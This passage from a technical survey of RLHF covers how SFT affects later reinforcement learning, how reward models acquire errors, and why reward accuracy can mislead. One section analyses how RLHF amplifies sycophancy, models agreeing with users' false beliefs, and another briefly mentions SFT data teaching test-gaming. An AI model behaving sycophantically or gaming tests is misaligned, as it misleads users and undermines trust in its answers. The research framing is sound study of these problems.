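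Training longer on the same examples was one cause of the mismatch between scores before and after reinforcement learning. Mistral's 12B model scored better after SFT with eight passes than with two, but worse after reinforcement learning. Some repetition still helped, as two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them in most experiments, both before and after reinforcement learning.

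The choice of SFT examples caused a similar problem. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but led to a lower score after RL. Kang and colleagues explain that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily and gains less from them. Teams that select SFT data by how much it improves the score right after SFT may therefore choose data that leads to a worse final model.

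*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that stronger SFT checkpoints can perform much worse than weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning. It attributes this to a mismatch between the source of the SFT examples and the policy that will later learn from its own responses. Its proposed method, PEAR, adjusts the SFT loss using importance sampling, which generally weights an example by its probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the source that produced it. PEAR can weight single tokens, blocks of tokens or whole responses. It raised pass@8 after reinforcement learning by up to 30 percentage points on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to nine problems.

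### Predicting the gain before paying for it

Since a reinforcement learning run is expensive, it would help to rank checkpoints beforehand. Pass@k at a large $k$ is a natural candidate because it gives credit for rare successes. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem right, the standard unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Kang and colleagues used 256 samples and $k = 64$. A problem with four correct answers among the 256 has a pass@1 of 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%. In the invented example above, pass@64 is 52% for checkpoint A and 98% for checkpoint B, which ranks them correctly.

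Their other predictor was the loss on held-out SFT examples. When training repeats the same data, this loss eventually rises even while benchmark accuracy keeps improving. The models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual order of final scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
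|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The loss column has gaps because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Pass@64 ranked checkpoints consistently well but predicted their final scores less consistently. When the amount of data and training varied, it explained 87% of the variation in final scores for Llama but only 57% for Mistral, with a standard error of 32 points. These correlations leave out Qwen3-4B, whose final scores hardly depended on its SFT. They therefore cover only cases where SFT mattered, and all of those cases used GRPO on mathematics.

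The InstructGPT team kept fine-tuning past the lowest held-out loss, which looks risky given these results. It is unknown whether this hurt InstructGPT later, and Kang and colleagues didn't test learned reward models or general requests.

Entropy takes less compute to measure than pass@64, but it doesn't show whether a policy's variety is useful. A policy that splits its probability evenly between a right and a wrong answer has the same entropy as one that splits it evenly between two wrong answers, but only the first gives reinforcement learning a right answer to reinforce. Low entropy can still indicate that a policy has stopped exploring, but exploration can fail even when entropy is high.

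### Four SFT methods before the same reinforcement learning

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) varied only the SFT loss. One of their baselines, DFT, multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives that token. Tokens that are already probable get larger weights, which makes them more probable and raises their weights again. PriFT breaks this loop by computing the weights once, from a frozen copy of the pre-SFT model.

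PriFT has two versions. PriFT-prob uses the frozen model's probability for the token as the weight. PriFT-mass adds up the frozen model's probabilities for all tokens that are no more likely than the example's token, and trains on the token only if the total is at least 0.5. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Their totals are 1.00, 0.60 and 0.25, so PriFT-mass would train on either of the first two at full weight and skip the third. PriFT-prob would give even the first a weight of only 0.40, much less than it would give a predictable comma or function word.

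After SFT, Wang and colleagues trained each checkpoint with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same settings for every checkpoint of a given model. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems, averaged over 16 tries, and the share of problems solved at least once in those tries. The 1.5B model's scores before reinforcement learning are its final scores minus the reported gains.

| Model | SFT method | Average accuracy before → after (%) | Pass@16 before → after (%) |
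|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Plain SFT | 17.8 → 32.2 | 50.3 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DFT | 31.4 → 35.2 | 54.2 → 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PriFT-prob | 31.4 → 38.6 | 63.7 → 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PriFT-mass | 32.7 → 39.0 | 64.5 → 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Plain SFT | 23.2 → 42.7 | 55.0 → 70.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DFT | 36.4 → 39.6 | 57.4 → 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | PriFT-prob | 36.7 → 46.2 | 63.8 → 70.2 |
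| Qwen3-8B-Base | PriFT-mass | 39.2 → 47.7 | 65.6 → 67.6 |

On the 8B model, DFT was 13 points ahead of plain SFT in average accuracy before RL and 3 points behind after it. On the 1.5B model, DFT kept its lead in average accuracy after RL but lost its lead in pass@16. PriFT-mass had the best average both before and after RL, so whether a high SFT score is a bad sign depends on how the method achieved it.

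Pass@16 would not have predicted the reversal, because DFT also led plain SFT on that measure before reinforcement learning. Sixteen tries may be too few to show DFT's disadvantage, since in a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B its success rate leveled off sooner than the others' as the number of tries grew toward 64. Wang and colleagues also found that DFT left a large fraction of tokens with almost no entropy on that model, while PriFT kept a broader spread. That fits their explanation that DFT narrows the policy too much for reinforcement learning to improve it. But they measured entropy on one model and ran reinforcement learning on two others, and they don't report how well entropy predicts the gain. Kang's correlations support using pass@64 to choose between checkpoints, but this experiment provides no similar evidence for using entropy.

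### Starting from a base model or from a few examples

All four methods in the table start with some SFT. The best-known model trained without it is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained in 2025 by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of long worked solutions, a step known as a cold start. R1-Zero became a strong reasoner without this step, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. R1 also went through further rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning, so one can't credit the cold start with all of the difference between the two models.

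Controlled comparisons disagree on whether supervised fine-tuning increases or reduces the gains from reinforcement learning. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9B Qwen3.5 model to play video games with a keyboard and mouse. 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the base model's success rate in Minecraft from 12.7% to 16.7%. For a version first fine-tuned on 6,044 recordings of gameplay, the same number of steps raised the success rate from 17.7% to 51.7%.

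The fine-tuned model's score before reinforcement learning did little to predict this. On a larger set of 300 Minecraft tasks, SFT had raised the success rate only from 9.2% to 10.5%, and the number of tasks solved at least once in eight tries from 106 to 120. But the model had also seen in the recordings how to hold keys down, turn the camera and combine several inputs in one action. It combined inputs in 65% of its turns when reinforcement learning began and in 93% after 100 steps, although it was never explicitly rewarded for doing so. Reinforcement learning took place in 16 purpose-built games rather than in Minecraft, which may be why even the eight-try results did not reveal how much the model could improve. A predictor such as pass@k is most likely to work when it is measured on the tasks that reinforcement learning will use.

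Kang and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning on mathematics solutions raised its score substantially, but the score after reinforcement learning fell with more passes of SFT. One plausible reason is that this base model could already solve many of the problems and had little to gain from imitating someone else's solutions, whereas the game-playing model needed to learn new actions.

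This fits the rule of thumb in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which considers SFT essential when the model doesn't know the task or can't succeed often enough on its own. Otherwise, a small amount of SFT may be enough. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early SFT checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning, even though SFT alone benefits from longer training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which SFT followed by reinforcement learning mostly sharpened the policy's distribution, while reinforcement learning directly from the base model could also raise pass@k at higher $k$. The methods that weight tokens by the model's own probabilities involve a similar trade-off. They protect what the model can already do but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for PriFT-prob,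 can suppress the updates needed to learn an unfamiliar subject.

### Cases missing from the SFT data

An SFT dataset can also omit rare but important situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) tested this with simulated patients and MedGemma-4B, a small medical model. The model could ask about symptoms and test results before choosing an action. Its reward was the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question asked. Because the simulator's rules were fully known, a program could compute the best strategy and generate example dialogues for SFT.

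Murphy and Saenz then removed 70% of the high-risk examples. The resulting model had an average reward of 0.337 over 200 test cases, and for 93% of them at least one of 12 attempts was close to optimal. On the 14 high-risk cases, however, its average reward was −0.285. The other 186 averaged about 0.38. Raising the high-risk cases to that level would have increased the overall average by less than 0.05, so the average alone could hardly have revealed the problem.

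They tried to fix the model with two forms of reinforcement learning. One gave extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, and the other trained questioning and decision-making in separate phases.

| Policy | Overall reward | High-risk reward | High-risk cases with a near-optimal attempt in 12 | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 3.0 |
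| Extra reward for informative questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 of 14 | 2.2 |
| Separate phases | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 of 14 | 4.3 |

Both methods avoided some of the worst outcomes but almost stopped following the correct procedure, which the SFT model could still produce for every high-risk patient. Murphy and Saenz suggest that GRPO may have reinforced similar but easier strategies, such as asking fewer questions or asking about everything. In the previous section's example, a common and decent response displaced the best one in the same way. Good coverage made it possible for reinforcement learning to correct the model, but was not enough on its own. When the SFT data contained no high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning could not reinforce that choice.

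Complete SFT data didn't guarantee safety either. On a separate task about renewing prescriptions, outcome-only GRPO raised the fine-tuned model's overall reward from 0.318 to 0.431 by cutting the average number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3. But its reward on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032, below the model's 0.151 before any fine-tuning. These results come from one training run per method and very few high-risk patients, so the exact sizes of the changes mean little, but they show that scores need to be broken down by risk both before and after reinforcement learning. Murphy and Saenz propose adding targeted examples or explicitly rewarding performance on high-risk groups, but didn't test either remedy. SFT data can also contain examples of harmful habits, such as gaming a test, which a later section covers.

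### How weak SFT data can inflate the gains from AI feedback

If SFT leaves a model worse than it could have been, the next stage gets credit for improvement that better SFT could have produced. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) raised this problem for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI critic replaces the human raters. At the time, popular open datasets contained example answers written by GPT-3.5, while the stronger GPT-4 supplied the feedback. An improvement over the SFT model could therefore come from reinforcement learning or from using a stronger model for the feedback than for the example answers.

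To separate the two, they used one set of prompts and varied which model wrote the example answers. In the usual arrangement, GPT-3.5 wrote answers to 10% of the prompts for SFT, and GPT-4 compared pairs of responses to the rest. This two-stage pipeline could beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts by more than 10 percentage points in win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. But SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts matched or beat the pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and gave the feedback, the feedback stage improved results little or not at all. Experiments with Claude in GPT-4's place gave a similar result.

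A toy problem in the paper, with 100 possible actions ranked by true reward, shows how this can happen. A strong teacher mostly chooses actions around the 80th percentile and a weak student around the 40th. The student can improve by learning from comparisons of its own actions, but those comparisons include almost no good actions, while imitating the teacher supplies good actions directly.

Another of their experiments suggests that sampling isn't the whole explanation, because the choice of base model affected the win rate far more than which model had produced the responses. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when it learned from comparisons that included its own responses, and 68.5% when those responses came from the weaker Llama 7B. Llama reached 45.0% with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's.

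The experiments used direct preference optimization on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy never received feedback on new responses as it improved. Sharma and colleagues also caution against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognize a detailed, well-informed answer than to write one, so the examples they write may be much worse than the answers they prefer. Imitation is an alternative to reinforcement learning only when whatever scores the answers can also write good ones, which an automatic test can't do.

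Later work shows the same attribution problem without an AI critic. In the *PriFT* experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base had an average accuracy of 29.9% before fine-tuning. Plain SFT lowered it to 23.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 42.7%. About a third of that 19.5-point gain only made up for what SFT had lost. Recovery accounted for three-quarters of the gain in pass@16, which went from 66.4% to 55.0% and then to 70.2%. Reinforcement learning still improved every checkpoint that Wang and colleagues tested, including those that SFT had not damaged in this way, so a damaging SFT stage can inflate the gain but doesn't explain all of it. They didn't repeat the comparison between teachers and critics, and it is still unknown how much of the gain in today's AI-judged pipelines comes from weak SFT data.

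## How the reward model acquires its errors

Most pipelines take the responses for comparison from the starting policy, so the reward model learns from many examples of what that policy usually writes and very few of anything else. People then add their own mistakes and preferences when they choose between the responses. The reward model's errors also depend on the pretrained model it starts from and how many comparisons it is trained on. Lambert distinguishes approximation error, where a reward model can't fit people's preferences, from estimation error, where it overfits the comparisons in its training set. More data reduces estimation error but doesn't correct biased labels, which even a perfect fit would reproduce.

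### What comparisons can and cannot determine

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the optimal policy, as the first section showed. Scores therefore aren't comparable across prompts, but this does little harm in training.

Missing comparisons within a prompt matter more. The responses to a prompt can be drawn as points, with a link between any two that someone has compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that comparisons can determine all the gaps between the responses' scores if every point is linked to every other, directly or through a chain. If the points fall into two unconnected groups, raising every score in one group by the same amount, however large, doesn't change the loss. A response that nobody has compared is a group of its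 own. A neural network will still score it by extrapolating from features it shares with other responses, but several choices of features may fit the comparisons equally well.

Length is a good example, because better answers are often longer. Suppose the starting policy nearly always writes one of three answers, each with one relevant fact per 100 words. One reward model counts relevant facts and another counts words in hundreds, so the two models' scores match on all three answers. The table adds a padded answer, which the starting policy produces once in 100,000 tries, and applies the closed form with $\beta = 0.5$.

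| Answer | Starting probability | Score from facts | Score from length | Probability after training on facts | Probability after training on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, 1 fact | 50% | 1 | 1 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 200 words, 2 facts | 40% | 2 | 2 | 33% | 3% |
| 300 words, 3 facts | 10% | 3 | 3 | 61% | 6% |
| 900 words, 1 fact | 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 0.0001% | 91% |

If the gold reward is the number of facts, training on the first reward model raises the mean gold reward from 1.6 to 2.6, and training on the second lowers it to 1.1. A set of 10,000 comparisons has an 18% chance of containing the padded answer. If the padded answer is missing, the two reward models have the same loss and accuracy, and a held-out test from the same source can't distinguish them, but a few comparisons between padded and concise answers would.

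*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) makes the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the gold reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best policy. A short calculation shows why this is true even with a KL penalty. If the reward model's average error over the starting policy's responses is $\varepsilon$, its error on a response with probability $p$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. To compete with a common response, the rare one needs a reward lead of only about $\beta\ln(1/p)$. As $p$ shrinks, the possible error grows much faster than the lead needed. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.00001$, the error can reach 100 points, while a lead of 11.5 is enough. For any fixed average error, a sufficiently rare response could therefore take over the policy.

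### Noisy and biased labels

Random mistakes by labelers shrink the gaps between scores. If labelers record the wrong choice 20% of the time, then for a single pair, a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.30, a gap of 2 becomes 0.99, and a gap of 6 becomes 1.38. No gap can exceed $\ln 4$, or 1.39, however bad the worse response is. The responses stay in the same order, but the worst ones are penalized much less than they should be. Halving $\beta$ would roughly restore the 2-point gap but leave the 6-point gap far too small. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels. The next section covers how well the models' accuracy predicted the results of training on them.

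Systematic bias is worse because collecting more labels only makes the reward model reproduce it more precisely. Take the simplest case, in which labelers prefer a response with some trait to one without it with probability $p$, and the trait is all that affects the score. The fitted gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and putting it into the closed form gives

$$\text{odds of the trait after training} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

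Suppose the trait is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, and labelers prefer agreement 60% of the time. The trained policy then agrees 39% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 68% with $\beta = 0.25$ and 96% with $\beta = 0.1$. Length works the same way. If labelers choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and half of the starting policy's answers are long, 88% of the trained policy's answers are long with $\beta = 0.1$.

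### Sycophancy from labels to policy

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generalize the calculation above to responses with many different scores. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. In the notation used here, they prove that

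$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exponentiated reward among the starting policy's responses. The theorem holds for any bounded trait, including length. For traits that a response either has or lacks, the change in frequency is also proportional to $p_0(1-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the share of the starting policy's responses with the trait. The bias therefore has little agreement to amplify when the starting policy almost never gives in to a false belief.

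Under weak optimization, comparing the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses is enough to predict which will become more common. Under strong optimization, a few high-scoring agreeing responses can make the policy sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user. One in 20 of these is especially charming and scores 3, the others score 0, and every correction scores 0.5. Agreeing answers have a lower average score, 0.15, and their share falls to 48% with $\beta = 2$. But stronger optimization raises their share to 54% with $\beta = 1$ and 89% with $\beta = 0.5$.

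Shapira and colleagues trace the average gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can create it. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap's sign depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins, not on how often it wins. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections and 1% of the time against the tenth. The average log-odds is then −0.09, so that one excellent correction is enough to make the reward model favor correction on average.

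One experiment tested how often public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. It used factual questions, adding either a user's incorrect guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

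They then applied best-of-n to ordinary samples from an instruction-tuned model. As $n$ grew, the answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, especially because they had measured the gaps on another model's responses. The reward models scored truthful answers higher on most prompts, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts users send. A PPO-trained version of the model was more sycophantic than its SFT version on the full set, which is consistent with the mechanism but doesn't show that the reward model caused the difference.

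People may favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses between the responses, as when a chatbot's users rate its answers. They didn't test this, but it matters for companies that train on user feedback. OpenAI did so before it rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o (covered in a later section).

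They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. In the example with charming answers, the penalty is 0.17 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.03 with $\beta = 0.5$, so a penalty chosen for a gentle run would be too small for an aggressive one. The correction keeps sycophancy at the starting policy's level and can't lower it further. It is also only a theoretical result in this paper, although earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman found that subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. In practice, a team needs a program that can recognize agreement with a false belief, and reinforcement learning can exploit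 that program's mistakes as well.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model usually begins as a language model with a new output layer, so it starts training with whatever associations the language model learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for these associations in ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

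The Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so it can't simply reflect how familiar each model was with the words. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, both before and after instruction tuning.

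The ten reward models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained two of their own, one from a 3B Llama model and one from a 2B Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first 4,000 steps and then stayed about the same for the remaining 5,600. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

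Even training on 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap between either of these reward models and one built on Qwen. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team's training method was designed to preserve the model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's biases too.

This result fits the earlier point about missing comparisons. When the preference data contain little that is relevant to a question, the reward model's scores can depend on the base model it was trained from. The result also weakens the case for the KL penalty as a safeguard. If a team builds the starting policy and the reward model on the same base, that base's preferences enter both factors of the closed form, and staying near the starting policy preserves them. However, the evidence so far is mostly about one-word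 answers, and Christian and colleagues measured scores without training policies on them. It is not known how much of the difference would appear in a chatbot's longer answers.

### Why a few missing comparisons can ruin a policy

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which collecting more data doesn't help because almost all of it is irrelevant to the question that matters. The example has four possible responses and two features that affect the true reward. The first feature lowers it by 1, and the second raises it by 0.1.

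| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | $n-1$ with X |
| X | Yes | No | −1 | $n-1$ with W, 1 with Y |
| Y | No | No | 0 | 1 with X |
| Z | No | Yes | 0.1 | None |

Only one comparison, between X and Y, gives any information about the first feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, X wins that comparison 27% of the time even though it is worse. When X wins, the plain fit treats the first feature as an advantage, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring response chooses W or X, whose true reward is at least 1 point lower than Z's. Increasing $n$ only adds comparisons between W and X, which both have the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every $n$ greater than 1.

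Their alternative is a pessimistic fit, which ranks each response by a low estimate of its reward:

$$\hat r(y) - c\,\sqrt{(\phi(y)-v)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(y)-v)}.$$

Here $\phi(y)$ lists the response's features, $v$ is a baseline, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared responses differed in each feature. The factor $c$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With Y as the baseline, the uncertainty about W and X doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, because only one comparison tested the first feature. The uncertainty about Z shrinks to zero, because W and X differ in exactly the feature that separates Z from Y. The pessimistic policy therefore avoids W and X and, with enough data, chooses Z, even though no comparison included Z. Its loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best response's features.

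These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features. For neural networks, whose features change during training, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations and interpret the KL penalty as one of them, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The approximation is rough because the penalty depends on how rare a response is under the starting policy, whereas the pessimistic fit depends on how uncertain the response's reward is. The KL penalty therefore applies in full to a rare response whose features are well understood, but barely applies to a common one with a misjudged feature.

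The same paper finds a smaller inefficiency in InstructGPT's method. The team split each ranking into pairs, which gives noisier estimates in large samples than fitting the probability of the whole ranking.

Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic that showed estimation error. The researchers split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's score kept rising on that reward model but not on the other. This test can detect errors specific to one half of the data, but not a bias that both halves share, such as a preference for agreement.

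### Distribution shift during reinforcement learning

As the policy improves, its responses become less like those in the preference data. A reward model with limited capacity can't be accurate on every response, and its training loss makes it most accurate on the responses that were common in the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy may therefore fail to produce the best reward model for a later policy.

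Their remedy is to reuse the old comparisons with new weights. If the current policy is $\pi$, a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_w)\,\pi_0(y_l)}.$$

The weighted loss then equals, on average, the loss on fresh comparisons from the current policy. In the bug-fixing example from the first section, after the bad run with $\beta = 0.25$, a comparison between the real fix and the confident bad patch would count about 3,000 times as much as one between the real fix and the polite reply. But only about 20 of 10,000 original comparisons would be of the first kind, so those few labels would largely determine the new fit.

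Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with such weights after every 100,000 training samples. They also reset the value network that PPO uses to predict rewards, and make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. A larger reward model, used in place of people, labels the comparisons and evaluates the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that this model scored above reference answers. The relabeling method in the third row samples new responses from the current policy and adds synthetic labels to them.

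| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.8 | 31.6 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO | 62.9 | 80.5 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| Relabeling | 57.1 | 72.8 | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| Reweighting, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

Reweighting beat PPO in all four settings, though by much less on chat than on summaries. It also beat PPO by 13 points when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the larger reward model as labeler and judge. Relabeling did worse than PPO in three of the four settings, perhaps because synthetic labels can repeat the old reward model's mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues implemented relabeling themselves because they found no public code. Only the first column averages several runs.

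It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate run on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and the full method won 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Keeping the old reward model and moving only the KL reference reached 67.5%, a gain of 7.9 points over PPO, compared with 9.0 for two stages of the full method and 12.1 for three. The language model experiments also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to control the variance, so a comparison that is a million times more likely under the new policy gets a weight of only 1.014. The ablation doesn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain could come from retraining itself. However, weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO didn't match the full method.

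Reweighting needs no new labels, but the team must train several reward models and know the starting policy's probability for every compared response, which rules out most public preference datasets. Retraining more often than every 100,000 samples gave worse results, possibly because the reset value network needs time to become accurate. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model continually to the current policy's responses during PPO, and reports faster training and better generalization than with a fixed reward model.

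None of these methods adds information about what people think of the new responses. Reweighting, for example, can't recover a comparison involving the 900-word padded answer if nobody made one. Fresh labels can supply that information, but they take time and money and may come too late. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives, because people then have nothing better to prefer. It also notes that overoptimization is hard to detect without labeled examples from the region the policy is exploring. Disagreement among several reward models can signal errors without new labels, but only errors that the models don't share.

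## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Engineers usually choose between reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. With $g$ for the gold reward and $\mathcal{D}$ for the source of the pairs, the accuracy on a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(g(x,y)-g(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

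Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, whereas reinforcement learning also responds to how much higher it scores. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own responses are:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

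Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad response equal probability. A narrow reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and a wide one scores them 0.8 and 0.2. Both models are 100% accurate, but their reward variances are 0.000025 and 0.09. Under REINFORCE, with a separate adjustable score for each response, the log-odds of the good response grow at a rate proportional to the gap between the rewards. Training on the narrow model therefore takes 60 times as long to raise the good response's probability to 90%. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, training on the narrow model never reaches 90%, because the optimal policy gives the good response a probability of only 55%. With the wide model, the optimal probability is over 99.9%.

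### Why low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for any policy that writes a response token by token. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time that gradient ascent with very small steps needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]^{-1/3}\Big),$$

where the average runs over the training prompts. The $\Omega$ hides factors that depend on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy, because a policy that hardly moves can't improve by any measure.

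The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of a softmax policy shrinks along with the reward variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training began, but Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives shrink too. For policies with a separate parameter for each response, they prove a stronger bound, in which the minimum training time is inversely proportional to the reward's standard deviation. This matches the factor of 60 in the example. These are all lower bounds on training time, so high variance allows fast progress but doesn't guarantee it.

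The next theorem compares two extreme reward models for the same starting policy. One ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, so training on it can take arbitrarily long. The other gives a score of 1 to one good response and scores close to 0, in the wrong order, to everything else. With 100 possible responses, this second model correctly orders at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs, those that include the good response, for an accuracy of at most 2%. Yet training on it raises the gold reward in a time at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$, where $y$ is the good response. The detailed theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, so at nearly every level some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training. Best-of-n, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

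A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent answer and −1 to all others. If the policy produces that answer with probability $p$, the reward variance is $4p(1-p)$, which is 0.36 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.0004 for $p = 0.0001$. So if two reward models each favor a different excellent answer, which one is better can change with the starting policy. This is the coverage problem again, because a reward model can only reward answers the policy already produces. The last two theorems assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so the experiments are needed to test whether the results hold without these assumptions.

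### Experiments with reward variance

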